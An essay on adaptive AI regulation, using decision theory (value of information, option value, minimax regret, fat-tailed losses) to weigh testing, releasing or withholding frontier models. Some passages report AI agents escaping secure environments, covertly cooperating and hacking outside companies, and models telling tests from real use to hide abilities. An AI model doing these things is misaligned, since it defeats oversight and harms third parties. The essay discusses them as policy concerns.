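# Adaptive regulation and sequential learning under unquantifiable AI risk

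## Why regulators want rules that can be revised

Under adaptive regulation, the regulator of a hazardous or fast-changing activity expects the first version of a rule to contain mistakes and arranges in advance to find and correct them. The idea owes much to environmental management, where officials have to act on ecosystems they only partly understand. It has drawn new interest with the arrival of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. Some researchers believe that such models could cause a catastrophe, others find the prospect implausible, and there is no body of past cases to settle the matter. The more familiar way to regulate is a one-time tradeoff judgment, in which officials weigh an activity's expected benefits against its expected harms and the decision then stands.

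### Weighing risks against benefits

A one-time judgment can be enough. In the United States, children under two may fly on a parent's lap, and the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), once considered requiring safety seats for them. The agency estimated that the seats could prevent five deaths in ten years. But parents would have to buy another ticket, and some families would drive instead, which is far more dangerous. If L is the number of deaths the seats prevent in the air, D is the number of additional road deaths if every affected family drove, and f is the share of families that switch to driving, then the rule saves L − fD lives on balance. This is positive only if f is less than L/D. Researchers put that break-even share at 5 to 10 percent, according to the University of Washington's *Proposal to require child restraint seats in airlines could cause more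 deaths* (2003).

In August 2005 the FAA dropped the idea of requiring plane tickets for children under 2. Nearly 43,000 people had died on American roads in the previous year and 13 on commercial flights, according to AviationPros' *FAA Decides Children Under 2 Won't Need Plane Tickets* (2005). The head of the National Transportation Safety Board objected that the decision left children at unnecessary risk. Analysts at the U.S. Department of Transportation (2011) later wrote that anyone who disputes the tradeoff between safer flights and more driving must believe either that ticket prices do not affect how families travel or that road and air carry the same risk of death. Estimates of the added deaths vary widely but support the same decision. Studies in the 1990s found 13 to 42 added highway deaths over ten years, and the FAA in 2011 found a rise of 72 in all transport deaths, according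 to *Why FAA's Child Seat Campaign Is Deadly* from CEI, a free-market advocacy group.

Every quantity in that comparison came from a long record of journeys and crashes. Without such a record, the answer depends on whose estimates are used. Suppose an activity brings a benefit B and carries a probability p of a loss C. Allowing it is beneficial on average if B exceeds pC, that is, if p is below B/C. If the loss is ten thousand times the benefit, that threshold is 0.01 percent. An expert who puts p at one in a million would then advise allowing the activity, and an expert who puts it at one in a hundred would advise against it, even though both calculated correctly.

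AI rules also have their equivalent of the family that takes the car. Strict rules in one country may lead developers to move to a laxer one, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call regulatory arbitrage. (More than 100 experts contributed to their assessment, among them nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations.)

### Catastrophes with no record to count

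One of the two kinds of AI catastrophe at issue here is loss of control, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to Bengio and colleagues, this requires systems that can undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Some experts think loss of control could end in human extinction. Others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

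In mass-casualty misuse, people use AI to help them make a weapon, typically a biological or chemical one. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot attach probabilities to them. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that frontier AI is a harder case because nobody can complete the list either. They contrast it with medicines. A regulator who worries that a new drug harms the liver already knows what liver damage is, how to test for it and what it does to patients. Trials can then show how often the damage occurs at a given dose. Medicine needed more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools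 and reporting systems that make such counting possible. AI has no comparable catalogue of harms, and regulators cannot assign probabilities to outcomes they cannot describe. Deep uncertainty is the term for situations in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or cannot list all the possible outcomes.

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far reveals little about the risk. Insurers often model total losses as a random number of events, each of random size, so that the expected loss over t years is λt times the average loss per event, where λ is the yearly rate of events. With no AI catastrophes to count, the record gives no information about the size of the losses and very little about λ. If the rate has been constant since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, the chance of four years without a catastrophe is e^(−4λ), which stays above 5 percent for any λ up to about 0.75. Four quiet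 years therefore cannot exclude a rate of one catastrophe every sixteen months at the usual 5 percent significance level. Assuming a constant rate also makes the record look more informative than it is, because the models of 2026 are not the models of 2022.

Smaller events do have a growing record. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. One target, in July 2026, was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November California sued OpenAI over loss-of-control incidents, which *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) counts at 80. The term covers much milder events there than in the definition above. Such a list can be used to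 calculate the frequency of incidents, but calculating the frequency of catastrophes also requires the fraction of incidents that would grow into one, which nobody knows.

### Rules that come too early or too late

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes the pacing problem in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as one "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Bengio and colleagues note that the best AI systems improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Some rules, for example, impose duties based on the computing power used to train a model. Developers have since learned to improve models by letting them compute for longer while they answer, which a training threshold does not measure.

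Speeding up legislatures would remove only part of the delay. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a 2026 paper on AI in robots, distinguishes observational, institutional and distributive lags. A parliament that votes quickly shortens the institutional lag, but because of the observational lag it may still be relying on last year's data.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that the law should not try to keep pace with technology at all. On this view, the general law of negligence, contract and fraud already applies to new inventions, and judges can extend it case by case. Statutes written for one technology may lock in early designs and favour the large firms that help to shape the statutes. Agencies must also go through so many procedural steps to amend a rule that they avoid amending it, which administrative lawyers call ossification. Ossification is a serious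 problem for anybody who proposes to regulate now and revise later. It is also a reason to write provisions for revision into the rule at the start, while the issue still has political attention.

Dickinson's remedy relies on courts, which mostly act after someone has suffered harm. Howell (2024) reaches a similar view from economics in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, arguing that rules cannot prevent outcomes nobody can foresee, that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and that insurance and redress are a better way forward than risk management. This approach is reasonable when a chatbot defames someone, but much less so when the harm exceeds what any firm or insurer could pay or leaves nobody to compensate.

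These cases differ in reversibility. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo it without unacceptable losses. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is the standard example, because the developer cannot recall the copies and users can remove the safeguards more easily. Publication may do no harm in itself, but it removes one possible response if harm appears later. Regulation can also be hard to undo, as Dickinson's argument implies, so irreversibility is a reason both for and against regulating. It is a stronger reason for regulating, because a legislature can repeal a bad statute, though with some difficulty, while extinction is permanent.

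The technology scholar David Collingridge gave the timing problem its classic form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote, as quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers and officials could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could have predicted its effect on city air. Once everyone could see the effects, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too. The pacing problem arises because institutions are slow, but even a fast institution would face Collingridge's dilemma, since the knowledge is missing when control is easy.

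Delay has another drawback when harm spreads. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI with an epidemic, in which closing borders works best early, when officials know least. Once the disease is everywhere, they know more, but closing borders no longer works. Regulators who wait for stronger evidence can therefore find that an intervention has become less effective.

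Collingridge's answer was to stop trying to predict and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Mistakes in such decisions are found quickly, and finding and fixing them costs little. Collingridge also recommended keeping several technical options open. A system of many small units, for instance, is easier to change than one with a few very large units. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers have neglected this part of the argument.

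Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, identifies a weakness in this argument. Correctability costs money, for monitoring among other things, and somebody has to decide how much to spend. That depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge had declared impossible. Nobody in 1908 could have priced a programme for monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy concludes that ignorance is usually a matter of degree and that decision-makers should use whatever foresight they have. The objection applies equally to adaptive regulation, because a regulator who plans to learn must already have some idea of what to look for.

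### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues restate the problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early, on thin evidence, may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but in the case of AI there is also an explanation for why evidence arrives so slowly. Tests before release are a poor guide to how a system behaves in use. Some models can distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release. Developers also know things about their systems that outsiders do not, and they have commercial reasons not to share them.

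Evidence goes out of date, too. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published the results of an exercise, discussed by Carpenter and colleagues, in which teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to what they could do. A year later, developers were adding safeguards because they could no longer be confident that this held for their newest models. The 2026 Safety Report has also dated. Its evidence ends in December 2025, and it describes the agents of the time as incapable of sustained autonomous operation. By August 2026, Hiscott and colleagues were reporting on agents that had cooperated covertly before attacking an outside company.

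Policymakers can ease the dilemma by accepting more kinds of evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues that they should use simulations, historical comparisons and deliberate attempts to make systems fail, as well as harms that have already occurred. It also calls for policies that generate evidence, such as duties to report incidents. This helps, but it does not settle what a government should do this year. People who favour early rules and people who favour waiting can both cite the evidence dilemma, and Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations.

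### Observing, judging, acting and revising

Adaptive regulation replaces a single decision with a repeated cycle. The regulator gathers evidence, for example by requiring developers to report incidents and test results, and judges whether it changes the estimated risk. It then tightens the limits, relaxes them or leaves them alone. After seeing what follows, it revises the rule, which may include changing what evidence it collects next. The risk estimate therefore only has to be good enough until the next round, whereas a one-time judgment needs an estimate good enough to last.

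The power to amend a rule does not by itself produce learning. Kolt and colleagues examined how several prominent AI frameworks can change. The US standards agency NIST calls its risk framework a "living document" and promises regular reviews, and the European Union's AI Act lets officials amend certain key provisions. President Trump revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI in January 2025, a revision brought about by a change of president. None of the frameworks specifies what information should lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues do not consider this necessarily a fault, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency also have limits. Planned adaptive regulation commits the regulator from the start to producing new knowledge and revising its rules in light of it.

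Regulators have several instruments for learning and revising their decisions. They can pay for tests or studies before deciding, which is worth doing when the results are likely to improve the decision. They can write planned reviews into a rule, so that somebody has a duty to re-examine it. Staged approval grants permission in steps, with each wider step depending on evidence from the one before. It has what economists call option value because it leaves later choices open. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off an agreed action.

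All of these rest on two assumptions. The first is that some warning sign short of catastrophe, one that should raise the estimated risk of catastrophe, will appear early enough for officials to agree on its meaning and act. The second is that people can still stop or undo what they did while they were learning. Lead in petrol met both conditions, though slowly and after great harm to health, because scientists could measure it and refiners could stop adding it. But an AI model that behaves well in every test and badly afterwards might give no warning, and nobody can take back model weights that thousands of people have copied. It is unclear how far a regulator can count on either condition when the harm is a loss of control or an engineered epidemic.

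## What information is worth before a decision

A regulator who distrusts a risk estimate can act on it anyway or spend time and money on a better one. The value of information is how much a decision-maker can expect to gain by learning something before choosing. Calculating it requires a probability, but experts don't always have to agree on one, because the best action is often the same over a wide range of probabilities.

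Let U(a, θ) be the payoff of action a when the unknown state of the world is θ. Somebody who must choose now takes the action with the highest average payoff, which yields max E[U(a, θ)]. Here E is the average over possible states and the maximum runs over the available actions. Somebody who could learn the state first would pick the best action for each state, and would receive E[max U(a, θ)] on average. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference:

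EVPI = E[max U(a, θ)] − max E[U(a, θ)]

The value of knowing the true state before a decision cannot be negative, because a person who knows the state can still choose whatever they would have chosen without knowing it. This value is only an upper limit on what a real test is worth, so *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), which proposes a scheme for deciding which trials of AI tools to fund, also requires an estimate of what the specific trial can reveal.

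### Releasing an AI system with and without a test

Suppose a company wants to release an AI system widely. Release is worth 100 if the system is safe and costs 1,000 if it is dangerous, and no release is worth 0. The numbers are invented. If p is the probability that the system is dangerous, the average payoff of release is

100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p

which is positive as long as p is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. With perfect information the company would release the system only if it was safe, for an average payoff of 100(1 − p). At p = 5 percent, release without any information yields 45 and perfect information yields 95, so the information is worth 50. The EVPI is 1,000p below the break-even probability and 100(1 − p) above it. It peaks at about 91 exactly at the break-even point, where the company has most reason to hesitate.

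Real tests make mistakes. This one catches 80 percent of dangerous systems, wrongly stops 10 percent of safe ones and costs 10 in delay. A company that tests first, and releases only what passes, collects 100 from nine safe systems in ten and loses 1,000 on two dangerous systems in ten:

0.9 × 100(1 − p) − 0.2 × 1,000p − 10 = 80 − 290p

Testing first is better than immediate release if 80 − 290p exceeds 100 − 1,100p, which happens when p is above about 2.5 percent. It is better than no release if 80 − 290p is above zero, which happens when p is below about 28 percent. An expert who puts the danger at 3 percent and one who puts it at 25 percent should therefore both vote for testing, although without a test the first would release the system and the second would not.

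The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the value an imperfect test adds before subtracting its cost. At p = 5 percent, testing first yields 75.5 before the cost of delay, so this test is worth 30.5. That is well below the 50 that perfect information is worth, but three times the test's cost.

Doctors have used the same reasoning since Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced it to medicine. Without a test, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above a single threshold. An imperfect test replaces that threshold with two, and testing makes sense only when the probability falls between them. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed attempts to find these thresholds for tuberculosis. Calculations from the harms of the disease and of its treatment suggested treating some patients at a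 probability of only 2 to 3 percent, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20 to 50 percent. The range for testing can be wide enough that testing makes sense despite such disagreements. One study put it at 8 to 97 percent for a stable hospital patient with HIV.

A poor test can have no such range. If the release test catches only 20 percent of dangerous systems, with everything else unchanged, testing first yields

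0.9 × 100(1 − p) − 0.8 × 1,000p − 10 = 80 − 890p

This is better than release only if p is above 9.5 percent, and better than no release only if p is below 9.0 percent. No probability meets both conditions, so the company is back to a single break-even value of about 9 percent. Experts who disagree about whether p is above or below that value will disagree about what to do.

### Tests that discriminate and results that someone can use

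Let s be the share of dangerous systems that a test stops and f the share of safe systems that it stops. A test helps most at the break-even probability of 1/11, where it is worth 90.9 × (s − f) before its cost. If the test costs 10, s − f must exceed 0.11 for testing to be the best choice at any probability. The difference is 0.7 for the good test and 0.1 for the poor one, so only the good test can be worth its cost. A test that stopped 80 percent of both dangerous and safe systems would be worth nothing, because its result would be equally likely whether the system was dangerous or safe.

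A trial may also measure the wrong thing. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* describes a shadow run, in which an AI tool works alongside the existing process without affecting it. This can reveal the tool's errors, but it has no value for learning about the benefits of using the tool.

The company needs to know how good its test is, though it does not need an exact probability of danger. Suppose p is 20 percent and the company believes that the test catches 80 percent of dangerous systems when it really catches 20 percent. Testing first then yields −98 instead of the +22 the company expected, while releasing nothing would have yielded 0. At this p, the test must catch more than 69 percent of dangerous systems to be better than no release. AI regulators may struggle to establish how many dangerous systems a test catches, since some models can distinguish a test from real use.

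Information is also worthless if nobody can still act on it. If the company has already published the model's weights, a failed test changes nothing. Obstacles that block only some responses reduce the value in proportion. If the company heeds only half of the alarms and releases the system after the rest, the good test stops 40 percent of dangerous systems and 5 percent of safe ones, and the range of probabilities in which testing is best shrinks to between 3.7 and 12 percent. If the company heeded fewer than about 16 percent of alarms, testing would not be worth its cost at any probability.

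*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of an AI agent in commercial use, describes a mild case of this. Evaluators reported findings every two weeks, but the firm changed the production system only three times in five months. After an April update, critical failures rose for six weeks before falling. Either the firm couldn't fix problems as fast as evaluators found them, or it was bundling its changes into a few large updates. Either way, frequent evaluation was worth less than it might have been.

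Results can also come too late. In the release example nobody is exposed to the system during the test, so the only loss from delay is the benefits forgone. A regulator of a chemical already in use must also count the harm that continues during testing. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of testing a hypothetical chemical to which 350 million people are exposed. One test takes a year and costs $5,000. The other takes five years and costs $5 million, but leaves much less uncertainty about the chemical's toxicity. On the initial information, a regulator balancing health against the cost of controls would cut exposure by 73 percent. In that scenario, waiting for the quick test reduced the expected cost to society by about $7 billion, while waiting for the better test raised it by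 about $2.3 billion because people remained exposed for so long.

The US Environmental Protection Agency applied this framework to one of its own choices in its *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP*, which compared an assessment built on a five-day animal study of gene activity with one built on a two-year rodent study. The faster assessment did better in most scenarios, although the agency presumed it to be less certain.

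### The value of keeping a choice open

Some decisions prevent people from using information they learn later. In the early 1970s economists noticed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores this loss. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry found that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will approve such projects too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached the same conclusion about developing natural land.

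Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set out the argument in two periods. Developing a tract of land now gives a benefit of B₁(1) in the first period and B₂(1, θ) in the second. The factor θ determines future benefits and becomes known only in the second period. Leaving the land alone gives B₁(0) now and the choice of whether to develop it later. An analyst who overlooks the fact that θ will become known would value that later choice at max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}. Its true value is E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]. The difference is the option value, which has the same form as the value of perfect information. It exists only if nobody develops the land in the first period, because development removes the later choice.

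This can reverse the AI company's decision. Suppose p is 5 percent, release means publishing the weights, and a year's research would reveal whether the system is dangerous. Publishing now yields 45 on average, so it passes a cost-benefit test. Waiting yields 95 minus the loss from a year's delay, so publishing now is correct only if that loss exceeds 50. If the company instead offered the system through its own servers, it could switch the system off on learning of the danger. Waiting would then have a smaller advantage, because it would avoid only the harm done before the switch-off.

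Fisher points out that postponing a decision is valuable only if something is learned in the meantime, and that what is learned matters only if the decision is still open. A moratorium during which nobody does any research may therefore have little option value. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of firms adopting AI, similarly distinguishes waiting, which teaches a firm nothing about its own operations, from paying for a limited pilot, which teaches it something.

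### When the prospect of learning favours less caution

The prospect of learning can weaken the case for strict regulation as well as strengthen it, because precautions can involve spending that cannot be recovered. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis notes that policies may require equipment that has only one use and cannot be converted if the policy turns out to be unnecessary. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, examined both effects for pollutants that accumulate. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less now to avoid damage it cannot undo, but it may also want to invest less in pollution controls, which it cannot sell if the damage turns out to be slight.

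The same algebra that favoured delaying release can favour delaying safeguards. Suppose safeguards have an unrecoverable cost of 30 and would prevent a loss of 1,000 that has a 5 percent probability. Building them now gives an average gain of 50 − 30 = 20. If research will show within a year whether they are needed, and no harm can occur before then, waiting gives 0.05 × (1,000 − 30) = 48.5, because the government pays for the safeguards only in the 5 percent of cases where it needs them. If harm may occur during the year, the gain from waiting is smaller, and building now is better if more than about 59 percent of the dangerous cases would do their damage in that year. So the prospect of learning favours caution only if the harm is harder to reverse than the precaution, or if the harm may occur before the research is finished.

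Most real choices are also matters of degree, which complicates the theory. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that expecting better information can push today's decision in either direction, depending on the shape of the payoffs. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) applies this to a product that may prove toxic, with damage that grows with total consumption. It compares two economies with the same beliefs today, only one of which expects research results. People who expect results have a reason to postpone sacrifices until they know whether the sacrifices are necessary. But their later consumption will depend on what the research finds, and cautious people guard against that uncertainty by consuming less of the product now.

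Gollier and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. Absolute risk aversion, −v″/v′ for a utility function v, measures how much people dislike a gamble. Prudence, −v‴/v″, measures how strongly a future gamble makes them save. In the common model with constant relative risk aversion γ, absolute risk aversion is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c at consumption c, so the condition reduces to γ < 1. Economists often assume a value above 1, in which case the prospect of better science justifies consuming more of the suspect product today.

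Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, showed that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning can still favour flexibility where the condition fails. They considered the cases where learning does not favour flexibility special and probably unimportant in practice. Their argument concerns choices of degree. For all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to publish a set of weights, the original result of Arrow, Fisher and Henry holds even if waiting has disadvantages.

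*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies the question to the pace of AI development. In its model, a developer can pause for safety research early or late. If the developer pauses late, stronger models may make the research more productive, and the findings have less time to go out of date. But the developer faces the earlier hazards without protection. An early pause is best if research productivity is constant and the findings remain fully valid for later models, but it may not be under other assumptions.

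All these models except the AI one assume that information arrives from outside, whatever anyone does. Guillouet and Martimort (2024), in *Acting in the Darkness*, observe the same of the literature since Arrow and Fisher. This matters for regulators because, in practice, people often learn about a hazard by exposing themselves to some of it, so complete caution can also mean learning less.

### Choosing without a probability

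If experts cannot agree on a single probability, a regulator can use a range. Statisticians call this approach imprecise probability, and *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) uses it to design rules for regulators who know less than the developers they regulate. In the release example, if the whole range lies between 2.5 and 28 percent, testing first is best at every value in it, so the regulator can decide without further theory.

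Suppose instead that the range runs from 1 to 20 percent. At 1 percent immediate release is best, with a payoff of 89 against 77.1 for testing first. At 20 percent testing first is best, with 22 against −120 for release. When the best action changes across the range, one can use the minimax regret rule. An action's regret in a given state (here, a probability) is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state, and the rule selects the action whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is 142 for release, 89 for no release and 11.9 for testing first. The rule therefore selects testing first by a wide margin, although it is not the best choice at every probability in the range.

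The answer changes if the company has no probabilities at all for the two states. It then compares only the payoffs in each state, and the payoffs of testing first are averages over the test's results.

| Action | Payoff if safe | Payoff if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Test first | 80 | −210 | 210 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Among these three actions, the minimax regret choice is now no release. The rule allows for the possibility that danger is certain, in which case even a good test lets through two systems in ten. If the regulator is willing to put an upper limit on p, the choice becomes immediate release for limits below about 5 percent, testing first for limits from there to about 62 percent, and no release above that. Someone still has to estimate the limit, though this is a much cruder estimate than a single value for p.

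A rival rule, maximin, goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald and selects the action with the best worst case. If p may be anything up to 40 percent, testing first has a worst average payoff of −36, so maximin selects no release, a more cautious choice than minimax regret, which still selects testing. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) explains that infrastructure planners often choose regret instead because rules that consider only the worst outcome can let a disaster scenario determine the decision, even when the choice has almost no effect on that disaster. In the AI case, a foreign rival might release an equally dangerous system whatever the company does. Minimax regret gives such a scenario little weight and depends mainly on scenarios in which the decision matters.

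Minimax regret can also favor stricter policy. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applied it to climate policy, measuring how far each candidate policy fell short of the best one under each of several versions of the model. The robust choice was to cut emissions faster.

These rules don't require probabilities, but they still rely on assumptions. According to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), decision theory concerns "known unknowns", so the decision-maker must still be able to list the possible states. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) adds that mainstream applications tacitly assume the policy will apply in the same setting that produced the evidence. For AI, this would mean assuming that systems behave in use as they did in testing.

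### When the size of the loss is unknown

The result of the example depended heavily on the figure of 1,000 for a dangerous release. If the loss is L instead, then by the same algebra testing first is best when p is between 20/(10 + 0.8L) and 80/(90 + 0.2L). Economic models of how to regulate a transformative technology also depend on the size of the possible damage, and Carpenter and colleagues ask how anybody would estimate the damage before it occurs.

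| Loss if dangerous | Release now if p is below | Test first if p is between | No release if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% and 28% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 0.25% | 0.25% and 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.025% | 0.025% and 0.40% | 0.40% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0025% | 0.0025% and 0.040% | 0.040% |

An expert who believes that p is 5 percent should favour testing if the loss is 1,000 but no release if it is 10,000. In the second case, a pass would not justify release, because two in ten dangerous systems also pass. As L grows without limit, the range of p in which testing is the best choice moves towards zero. With an infinite loss, the company should never release the system if there is any probability of danger. Testing is then worthless unless the test catches every dangerous system, because otherwise no result could change the decision.

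Averaging over possible losses can still give an infinite result. Suppose that, given danger, the loss is 1,000 with probability 90 percent, 10,000 with probability 9 percent, 100,000 with probability 0.9 percent, and so on, with each tenfold larger loss a tenth as likely. Every step adds 900 to the average. If the largest possible loss is a million, the average is about 3,600, and if it is ten billion, about 7,200. If there is no largest possible loss, the average is infinite. Statisticians say that distributions like this, in which extreme outcomes become rarer too slowly to ignore, have fat tails.

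Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008) that such tails are hard to avoid. People have only a limited number of observations from which to estimate how widely outcomes vary, so the estimate of the spread is itself uncertain, and averaging over the possible spreads fattens the tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin. Weitzman also made the standard economic assumption that an additional unit of consumption becomes ever more valuable as people approach having nothing. In his model, that value rises faster than the probability of extreme poverty falls. The amount society should sacrifice now to secure a little more consumption in the future therefore has no upper limit, unless the analyst sets a floor below which consumption cannot fall. This result became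 known as the dismal theorem, because the answer depends on a floor that analysts cannot determine from the evidence.

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under restrictive assumptions. If utility fell without limit as consumption approached zero, people would pay almost anything to remove a minuscule risk of ruin, and they do not. Robert Pindyck showed that once the value of an additional unit of consumption has an upper bound, a fat-tailed risk need not justify more spending than a thin-tailed one. Weitzman answered Nordhaus in a March 2009 paper, and Weitzman (2011) later described himself as "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular mathematics. The critics have the better case on the mathematics, since a bounded loss is more believable and removes the infinity. But Weitzman's practical point still holds, because somebody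 has to choose the bound, and in the table above that choice can decide whether to test, release or refuse.

Infinite gains cause the same problem as infinite losses. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much risk of human extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth from AI. With realistic risk aversion, the planner accepts very little. This changes only if the benefits of abundance can grow without limit, because they can then outweigh extinction on average. Even then, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

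An expected loss can still be calculated when the possible loss is very large but finite. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York began operating in 2000, physicists debated whether its collisions might destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses bounds of 10⁻¹⁵ per year or lower on the probability of such an event. If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive now, an annual probability of 10⁻¹⁵ corresponds to an average of 0.000008 deaths a year. The paper concedes that such a strict bound might be excessive under some forms of cost-benefit analysis, given the scientific benefits.

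Nordhaus also made another objection, which matters more to a regulator who plans to learn. In his view, tail risks are most alarming when society cannot learn about them and act in time, and Weitzman's theorem allows for no correction along the way. If a hazard gives early evidence of its size, people can stop before they reach the extreme outcomes that make the average grow without limit. They cannot if the harm appears only years after the exposure.

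## Learning about a catastrophe that shows only after a delay

Once people are using a technology, each year without a disaster is some evidence that it is safe. Such a year is reassuring if a disaster would follow its cause within months, but it means little if the delay would be a decade, because the cause may already have occurred. Economists have worked out how fast a society should proceed when it learns in this way, and the answer depends on what people can still do after something has gone wrong.

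### Adoption that starts slowly and then speeds up

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a technology, with generative AI in mind, that every sector of the economy could adopt. It raises the growth rate of output, but it may also bring a disaster. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming at all. If one is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ, so the chance that it arrives in a short time dt is λdt. Each quiet moment multiplies the odds of disaster, μ/(1 − μ), by 1 − λdt, and the probability therefore falls at the rate

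dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

After t years without a disaster, a starting belief μ₀ that one is coming falls to μ₀e^(−λt) / (1 − μ₀ + μ₀e^(−λt)). Acemoglu and Lensman set μ₀ at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also count lesser disasters. They set λ at 0.05, so a disaster that is coming arrives after 20 years on average.

When the disaster strikes, each sector that uses the new technology suffers yearly damage of δ times its output, where δ runs from 1 to 5 across sectors. With probability η = 0.5 the sector is stuck and cannot return to the old technology. Let N be a sector's output with the new technology, growing at rate n, and O its output with the old one, growing at rate m, and let r be the discount rate. A planner who cares about the whole economy should switch the sector once

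N − O > μλη × [O/(r − m) + (δ − 1)N/(r − n)]

The left side is the gain in output this year. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance of a disaster that leaves the sector stuck. The bracket is the present value of the loss from being stuck, which is the old technology's output, lost for good, plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output.

The table applies this rule with a 4 percent discount rate, 2 percent growth under the old technology, and equal output at the start.

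| Quiet years | Probability that a disaster is coming | Sectors switched if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Sectors switched if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption accelerates even though learning slows down. The expected loss is proportional to the probability μ, so the damage a planner can tolerate grows roughly with 1/μ. It doubles when μ falls from 4 to 2 percent, just as it does when μ falls from 20 to 10 percent. The widening gap in output between the two technologies also accelerates adoption.

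More surprisingly, the faster technology should take longer to spread, although its adoption starts earlier (after about 9 years, against 18). Damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so it grows faster when the technology does. A net damage of 1 this year that then grows with the technology has a present value of 71 at a growth rate of 2.6 percent and 500 at 3.8 percent. A few years of delay forgoes few of the benefits, because most of them lie far in the future. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero. These results assume that a disaster would make the technology do more harm than good in every sector. If damage were small enough that the technology was still worth using in some sectors, faster growth could justify faster adoption there.

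Private firms would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for social media platforms. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage its firms ignore would correct both errors, but a regulator would need to know the damage in each sector. A cruder policy bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leaves the others free. In the model, some version of this policy always does better than no regulation.

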